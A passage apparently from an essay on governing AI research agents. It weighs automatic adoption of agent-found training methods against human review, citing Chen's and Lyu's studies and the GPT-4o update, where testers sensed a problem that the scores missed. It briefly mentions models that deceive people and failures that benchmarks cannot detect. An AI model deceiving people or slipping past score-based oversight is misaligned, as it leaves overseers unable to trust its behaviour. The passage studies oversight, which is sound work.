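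This rule protects a single model, but it doesn't slow the development of AI as a whole. When training costs less, developers can run more experiments, and some of those will lead to more capable systems. Anyone worried about that pace has a reason to object to automatic adoption even when every proof is correct. But a limit on the total computation used for training would address the concern more directly than delaying individual kernels, and it would apply equally to training that uses kernels written by people.

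### What human review adds

The policy also assumes that people make better decisions than software about changes that alter behavior, which isn't obvious when the evidence consists of scores. A reviewer who approves every recipe that passes a statistical threshold only adds delay, because a program could apply the same threshold. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, and produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them. Human ideas didn't improve the search either, since 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

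Human testers of the GPT-4o update noticed that something was wrong when the scores did not show it, but the people in charge trusted the scores. Human review therefore helps only if the reviewer has the authority to stop a release on a suspicion and the time to investigate it. Someone also has to weigh gains against losses, because no statistical test can determine whether a model that deceives people less but scores 10 points lower on following instructions is an improvement. That depends on what the model is for.

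Lyu and colleagues found another weakness in AI agents that people may be able to make up for. Agents based on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were better at tuning existing methods than at inventing new ones that also worked in other settings. They had trouble designing experiments and deciding how to use a limited number of trials, and more computation or information did not solve this. These findings don't contradict Chen and colleagues' more favorable results, which came from a later model and from problems for which people had already chosen the tests.

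Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. In their own study, they read about 25 of a benchmark's examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting it. They expect people to keep choosing and building benchmarks, because existing ones become too easy as models improve. They also warn that some dangerous failures may have no benchmark because they are new or too rare in current models, which would leave the agents with no score to improve.
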